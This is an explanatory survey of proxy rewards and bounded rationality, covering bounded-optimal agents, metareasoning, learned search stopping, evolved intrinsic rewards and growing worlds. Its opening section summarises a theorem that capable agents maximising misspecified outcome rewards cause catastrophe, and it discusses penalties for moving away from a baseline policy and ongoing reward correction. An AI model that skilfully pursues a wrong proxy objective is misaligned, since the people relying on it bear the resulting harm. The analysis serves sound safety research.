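*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe when given almost any fixed reward for outcomes. The paper defines catastrophe as performance below a safety threshold v, which is no higher than the performance of the best policy chosen without knowledge of the world or the objective. Random or simple behaviour can therefore be safe, even though skilful pursuit of the wrong outcome is dangerous.

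Their theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true objective that a safe proxy must contain:

```
bits  ≥  (1/p) · [ v · log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)) ]
```

The quantity u describes the result of perfectly maximising a reward unrelated to the objective. It is the average true score plus half the standard deviation. The quantity p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If most outcomes are unattainable, the proxy has to identify many good ones so that the agent can reach at least one.

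Suppose v is 0.5, u is 0.01 and p is one in a billion. The bracket is then about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is equivalent to a few hundred books of plain text, which is a lot to specify but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger minimum because they suppose that describing even one safe outcome could take terabytes. The bracket reaches that size only if u is extraordinarily small. Nobody has measured u or p for a real system.

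The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share a reward. The minimum then depends on the probability p that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. If people's judgements extend to broad groups that an agent can nearly always reach, p is close to 1 and the minimum may be only a few bits. Marklund and colleagues think this unlikely, since outcomes similar to an unattainable one are often unattainable too. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how well a reward generalises from the cases people have judged.

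Both theorems describe an agent that knows its environment, maximises the proxy perfectly and never receives a corrected reward. For a weaker agent, Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result. They penalise the agent for moving away from a baseline policy:

```
maximise   λ · (expected proxy reward)  −  (distance from the baseline)
```

A larger λ allows stronger optimisation. Some proxy and some positive λ do better than the baseline, however little information the designer can provide, as long as some of the equally promising baseline policies can turn out better than others. But the proof doesn't show how to find such a λ, and the improvement could be tiny.

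Limiting the agent this way also rules out good plans far from the baseline, including solutions people haven't thought of. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer update the reward while the agent acts, to correct it as new problems appear. This would take continuing human attention, and they leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

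## What do theories of bounded rationality say about the comparison as compute grows?

Theories of bounded rationality imply that a proxy reward loses its advantage on a fixed task as computing power grows, because more computation removes the limits that the proxy makes up for. The advantage can last if the agent's tasks grow along with its computing power, or if the proxy contains information that the agent can't work out for itself.

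### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare several standards that a designer could set for an agent. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the best expected result, which no real machine can do in a complex environment because working out that action takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking, but a chess program of this kind might take 10^50 times too long. Their own proposal is bounded optimality, which applies to whole programs instead of single actions:

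```
l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ 𝓛_M}  V(l, M, E)
```

Here M is the machine and 𝓛_M is the set of programs it can run. V is the average score over a set of environments E when M runs the program l.

The score comes from the designer's utility function. Russell and Subramanian point out that a program may contain a copy of this function but doesn't have to. A proxy reward is therefore one part of the program, like the planning depth. The optimal reward problem is a restricted version of this search in which only the reward can vary. The best program may not use a reward. In the corridor, a program that always steps right reaches the food in 10 steps without planning.

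Bounded optimality can also favour using both planners. Russell and Subramanian study agents that choose from a list of decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to run a quick procedure first, then a slower one, and act on the best result available at the deadline.

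For example, suppose a shallow planner with a proxy reward takes 1 second and scores 0.6 on the true objective, while a deep planner takes 8 seconds and scores 0.9. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 10 seconds, and the agent scores 0 if neither planner has finished.

| Machine speed | Shallow planner only | Deep planner only | Shallow, then deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
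| 4 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Running the shallow planner first adds 0.39 to the deep planner's score on the slowest machine, but only about 0.02 on the fastest.

Russell and Subramanian tested such sequences in a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The networks' accuracy came from an assumed formula, so this result shows the value of a good sequence but doesn't establish how much a real sorter would gain.

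### Allowing a faster machine

Finding the exact best program is rarely possible. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. In its average-case form, a program l meets the standard if there is some number k such that, for every other program l′,

```
V(l, kM, E)  ≥  V(l′, M, E)
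```

where kM is the same machine made k times as fast. The program may be slower than its competitors, but only by a constant factor. There is also a worst-case form, which compares the programs' lowest scores at each level of complexity and ignores environments below some level.

Suppose the machine has 4 units of computing time per decision, enough for a depth-1 planner with the bonus for steps to the right. This planner walks straight to the food however long the corridor is. For a full search on the true objective to do the same, the machine would have to be 256 times as fast when the food is 10 steps away, about 260,000 times as fast at 20 steps and about 275 billion times as fast at 40. No constant speedup is enough for every length, so the full search fails the worst-case form of the standard, while the planner with the proxy meets it. Much of the gap comes from the search method,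 though, because a planner that stored its result for each cell would need far less extra speed in long corridors.

A designer who doesn't know the decision time in advance can use what Russell and Subramanian call a universal program. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then those for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program built for any particular deadline. With a deadline of 6 seconds, for example, the programs for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds take 15 seconds in total, or 3.75 on the faster machine, so the agent has the 8-second program's result in time. That result is at least as good as any 6-second program's. A designer could use shallow planners with proxies for the short deadlines and deeper planners on the true objective for the long ones.

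### Deciding when to stop searching

Rational metareasoning, which Russell and Wefald set out in *Do the Right Thing* (1991), lets the agent choose how long to deliberate. Before each computation, the agent compares how much the result is likely to improve its choice with how much it would lose by delaying.

Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, apply this to a planner that searches a few steps ahead and uses habits as leaf values. A habit here is a stored average of the rewards that followed an action in the past. Suppose the agent knows the value of its best plan so far and is considering one more step of search on another plan. Let s be the standard deviation of the change that this step would make to the other plan's estimated value. If these changes follow a normal distribution, the expected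 gain is

```
gain = s · [ φ(z) − z · (1 − Φ(z)) ],      z = (best plan − other plan) / s
```

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. The gain is small when the other plan is far behind or its estimate is unlikely to move much.

Suppose the best plan is worth 10, the agent estimates the other at 9, and s is 2. Then z is 0.5 and the expected gain is 0.40. Sezener and colleagues treat a search step as giving up the reward the agent would earn on average in the same time. If a step takes 0.1 seconds and the agent earns 2 per second, it gives up 0.2, which is less than the expected gain, so it searches. Suppose this step raises the estimate to 9.2 and the next step has an s of 1. The expected gain is now 0.12, which is less than 0.2, so the agent stops and takes the best plan. On a machine twice as fast, the agent would give up only 0.1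 during the next step and would continue, provided it still earned 2 per second.

In this framework, a good proxy saves computation because it leads a short search to a plan that further search is unlikely to improve. A bad proxy can make the agent stop too soon. If it wrongly added 3 to the best plan in the example, the expected gain from the first step would fall from 0.40 to 0.02 and the agent wouldn't search at all. A faster machine wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the agent decides how much of the extra speed to use.

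The rule can also stop too soon because it judges one computation at a time. In cell 0 of the corridor, increasing the depth from 5 to 6, or from 6 to 7, can't change the planner's choice on the true objective, but a depth of 10 reveals the food. An agent could consider whole sequences of computations, but Russell and Subramanian warn that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original decision.

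### Learning how long to search

An agent can instead learn from experience when to stop searching. *Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) modifies Thinker, an agent that uses a neural network to choose each step of a tree search and normally takes a fixed number of steps before acting. Wang added a penalty for each step and an action that ends the search. The network learns to maximise the task's reward minus these penalties.

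The agent had to pack a knapsack from nine items without exceeding a weight limit. The best packing was worth 1, and two harder versions of the task gave a bonus of 1 or 2 for finding it. Wang compared the agent with versions of Thinker that always took between 3 and 19 steps.

| Bonus | Penalty per step | Learned stopping: score | Steps | Best fixed length: score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
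| None | 0.0001 | 0.981 | 7.9 | 0.962 | 19 |
| None | 0.002 | 0.933 | 3.0 | 0.900 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | 3.8 | 1.600 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.672 | 19.8 | 2.767 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 2.789 | 9.8 | 2.731 | 19 |

*Selected results from Wang's experiments. Scores include the penalties.*

The agent usually did better than the best fixed length and took fewer steps. But with the largest penalty, it learned to stop too early and did much worse.

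With the bonus of 2, the agent also scored higher when it trained with a penalty of 0.0005 than when it trained with none, even with the penalty subtracted from its score. This held for all six penalties from 0.0001 to 0.002. The penalty therefore worked as a proxy reward for a designer who cares only about the packing, although an unusually poor result without a penalty could also explain the pattern. The scores don't count the computation each agent used to train for 6.4 million moves.

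### Limits as an explanation of behaviour

Psychologists use the same theories to explain observed behaviour. They ask which limits would make that behaviour the best a person or animal could do, an approach called computational rationality or resource-rational analysis.

Sezener and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had either 2,000 or 700 milliseconds to choose a route through a three-step decision tree. Both groups planned a few steps and then relied on habit, but the group with less time planned fewer steps. The model predicts this because each search step takes time. It also predicts that people plan less as they practise, because their habits become more accurate and there is less to gain from searching.

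In another experiment, people chose a sequence of two to eight moves, some of which involved a large loss. They were less likely to consider what came after a loss of 140 than after a loss of 70. Other researchers had explained this as a reflex that stops people from thinking past a bad outcome. In the model, stopping there saves time, because a plan that starts with a very large loss is unlikely to be the best one.

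The model doesn't fit all the data. It usually finds the best sequence, but people often missed it when it contained a large loss, even with only four sequences to compare. Sezener and colleagues suggest that people stop searching before they have to, but a reflex could also explain the misses. Explanations based on limits face this difficulty in general, because a researcher who can choose the limits can make many different behaviours look optimal.

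### Evolution as the designer

Habits that estimate value where a search stops serve as leaf values, but proxy rewards have a larger role in explaining motives. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes experiments in which monkeys worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without any outside reward, and rats crossed electrified grids to explore new places. Exploring helps animals survive, but they don't have to learn this for themselves. The paper treats evolution as a designer that scores animals on reproductive success and gives them rewards for other things too, such as exploring.

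They tested the idea with a simulated animal in a six-by-six grid with two boxes, placed in different corners in different worlds. To eat, the animal had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escaped. Fitness was the number of times it ate. In one version, the animal lived for 20,000 steps but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version usually gave the animal −0.05 when it was hungry, but only −0.01 when it had just opened a box. The animal therefore opened boxes even while they were empty, and by the time food appeared, it had learned where they were and how to open them. It ate more over its life than animals with the best reward based on fitness alone. Those animals mostly waited near one box for it to close so that they could open it again. Some other rewards led animals to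 open boxes even more often, but those animals spent too little time eating.

These animals did no look-ahead search, but the experiment shows a limit that faster computation alone can't remove. During the first half of an animal's life, nothing in its experience indicates that boxes will later contain food. The reward supplies this information because it was chosen by scoring whole lifetimes in many worlds. A faster planner without that information would have no reason to practise opening boxes.

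### Incentives for human planners

Computers can also design rewards for people, whose planning doesn't get faster when computers do. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement*, using a potential-based reward with the optimal long-run value V\* as its potential. They showed people these rewards as points in a game.

Suppose someone can work on an essay tonight, which feels like −2 but leads to a situation worth 10, or watch television, which feels like 1 but leads to a situation worth 4. Working is worth 8 in total and watching television is worth 5, so V\* is 8 tonight. Without a discount, the method adds 10 − 8 = 2 points for working and subtracts 8 − 4 = 4 points for watching television. The immediate totals are then 0 for working and −3 for television, so even someone who looks only one step ahead will choose to work.

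In four increasingly realistic experiments, Lieder and colleagues found that such points could help people make better decisions faster and procrastinate less. A computer has to solve the task before it can calculate the points, so this approach depends on the designer's computer being much better at planning than the person. Faster computers would make the approach usable for more tasks, but they would also make it easier to just tell people what to do. The approach would still need an accurate description of what each person wants.

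### Six types of agent

Sorg and colleagues define six types of agent to state more exactly how a proxy's benefit depends on an agent's limits. The types differ in how much choice the designer has over the reward and the other settings. In the table's corridor example, the designer's usual planning depth is 2, the hardware allows depths up to 5, and the possible rewards are food alone and food with a bonus of 0.001 for steps to the right.

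| | Usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objective | A: 74 steps | B: 35 steps | C: 10 steps |
| Best available reward | D: 10 steps | E: 10 steps | F: 10 steps |

Moving right or down in the table never makes the agent worse, because the designer keeps all the old options. But this ordering doesn't determine whether it is better to plan more deeply on the true objective (B) or to give a shallower planner a proxy (D). In this example D is better. If the only available bonus were for steps to the left, D would take 74 steps, the same as A, and B would be better.

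Sorg and colleagues conjecture that E does better than B in many environments. If they are right, even a designer who has found the best settings within the limits can gain from using a proxy. Their experiments compared A with D instead, because the best settings are usually too hard to find.

The paper's other conjecture is that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a proxy. The paper states this for agents E and F, but the reasoning fits C and F. For C and F, the conjecture follows almost directly from the definitions, because the settings without limits include every possible rule for choosing actions from past observations.

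A proxy's benefit eventually shrinks as the available agents approach this limit, but it can rise first, as it did for the foraging bird. In the corridor, the bonus saves nothing at depth 0, 81 steps at depth 1, 25 at depth 5 and nothing at depth 10. If a designer's planner is very weak, a faster computer might therefore make a proxy more useful at first.

The definition of an unlimited agent also assumes more than unlimited computation, because the designer chooses C's behaviour by how well it scores in the actual environment. That choice can reflect facts the agent has never observed. The animal with the empty boxes would need such information to match C, however fast it could think.

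### Worlds that outgrow their agents

The conjecture is about a fixed environment, but people often use faster computers for harder tasks. The opposing view, which Javed and Sutton (2024) call the big world hypothesis, is that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent must act on a limited understanding of it. If this remains true as computers improve, agents will never get close to the unlimited case in those problems.

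There are good reasons to expect this. The world includes other agents, whose computers also get faster. Something similar happens in biology. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, cites experiments in which viruses accumulated genetic changes faster when the bacteria they infected could also evolve. Better sensors also give an agent more to take into account.

The computation needed for search grows exponentially with depth, which makes it hard for an agent to plan far enough ahead if its tasks get longer as its computer gets faster. Suppose that each time the computer doubles in speed, the designer uses it in a corridor twice as long.

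| Distance to the food | Relative speed | Depth on the true objective | Steps on the true objective | Steps with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 6 | 216 | 20 |
| 40 | 4 | 7 | 1,129 | 40 |

The proxy's lead grows from 25 steps to 1,089, even though the planner using the true objective searches deeper each time. If the corridor grew by only one cell with each doubling of speed, the lead would stay at 25 steps. The lead disappears only if the planner's search becomes deep enough to cover the distance.

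However, the example assumes that the same bonus works in every corridor. In a growing world, a designer is more likely to miss something important, so a good proxy may also be harder to find. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a learning agent whose program is too small may never settle on one best design and will have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete. A proxy might become obsolete too, and the designer would have to keep searching for new ones. In the earlier example, the proxy took less total compute than deep planning only from the 981st decision, counting the search for it. If it became obsolete after 500 decisions, it would never save as much compute as the search used.

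Some tasks do not grow as computers get faster. The board and rules of Othello, for example, stay the same. The conjecture and the big world hypothesis are therefore compatible, and which matters more to a designer depends on whether computing power or the task grows faster.

### Work saved for later

Sunehag offers a way to compare agents on both kinds of task. The theory counts all the work an agent does, including choosing what to compute and reading stored results. An agent's "grasp" of a task is the set of performance levels it can reach with each amount of work. One agent's grasp dominates another's if the first agent can reach every level the second can, with no more work than the second needs.

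There is a crossover budget in the corridor because each planner needs less work than the other at a different level of performance. On the earlier figures for planning work, reaching the food in under 100 steps on average takes 2 units per decision with the true objective and 4 with the proxy. Reaching it in under 20 takes 128 units with the true objective and still only 4 with the proxy.

A proxy that the designer found earlier is an example of what Sunehag calls work-reducing information, meaning stored information that lowers the work needed for a task. A small improvement in each attempt's chance of success can save many attempts. If an agent's attempts succeed 10% of the time, it needs 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. If stored information raises the success rate to 40%, it needs only 5.

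The saving can also grow with the size of the problem. Sunehag considers a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds the value of its right-hand neighbour, and 1 + 1 counts as 0. Finding the value of one cell after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, most of the terms cancel, and the answer is the sum of two starting cells. For 1,024 steps, these are the cells at each end of a stretch of 1,025. A program that uses this shortcut can scan across the stretch and add the two values, which takes about 500 times less work than the simulation. For about a million steps, it takes about 500,000 times less.

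A proxy with this property would become more valuable as the designer moved to larger tasks. But finding one can take a lot of work, which Sunehag measures separately, and a proxy that helps on the tasks used to find it may not help on later ones. A designer can also store earlier work in a form other than a reward. Sunehag's example is a neural network that can play chess strongly without searching, after being trained on move values from a chess engine's search.
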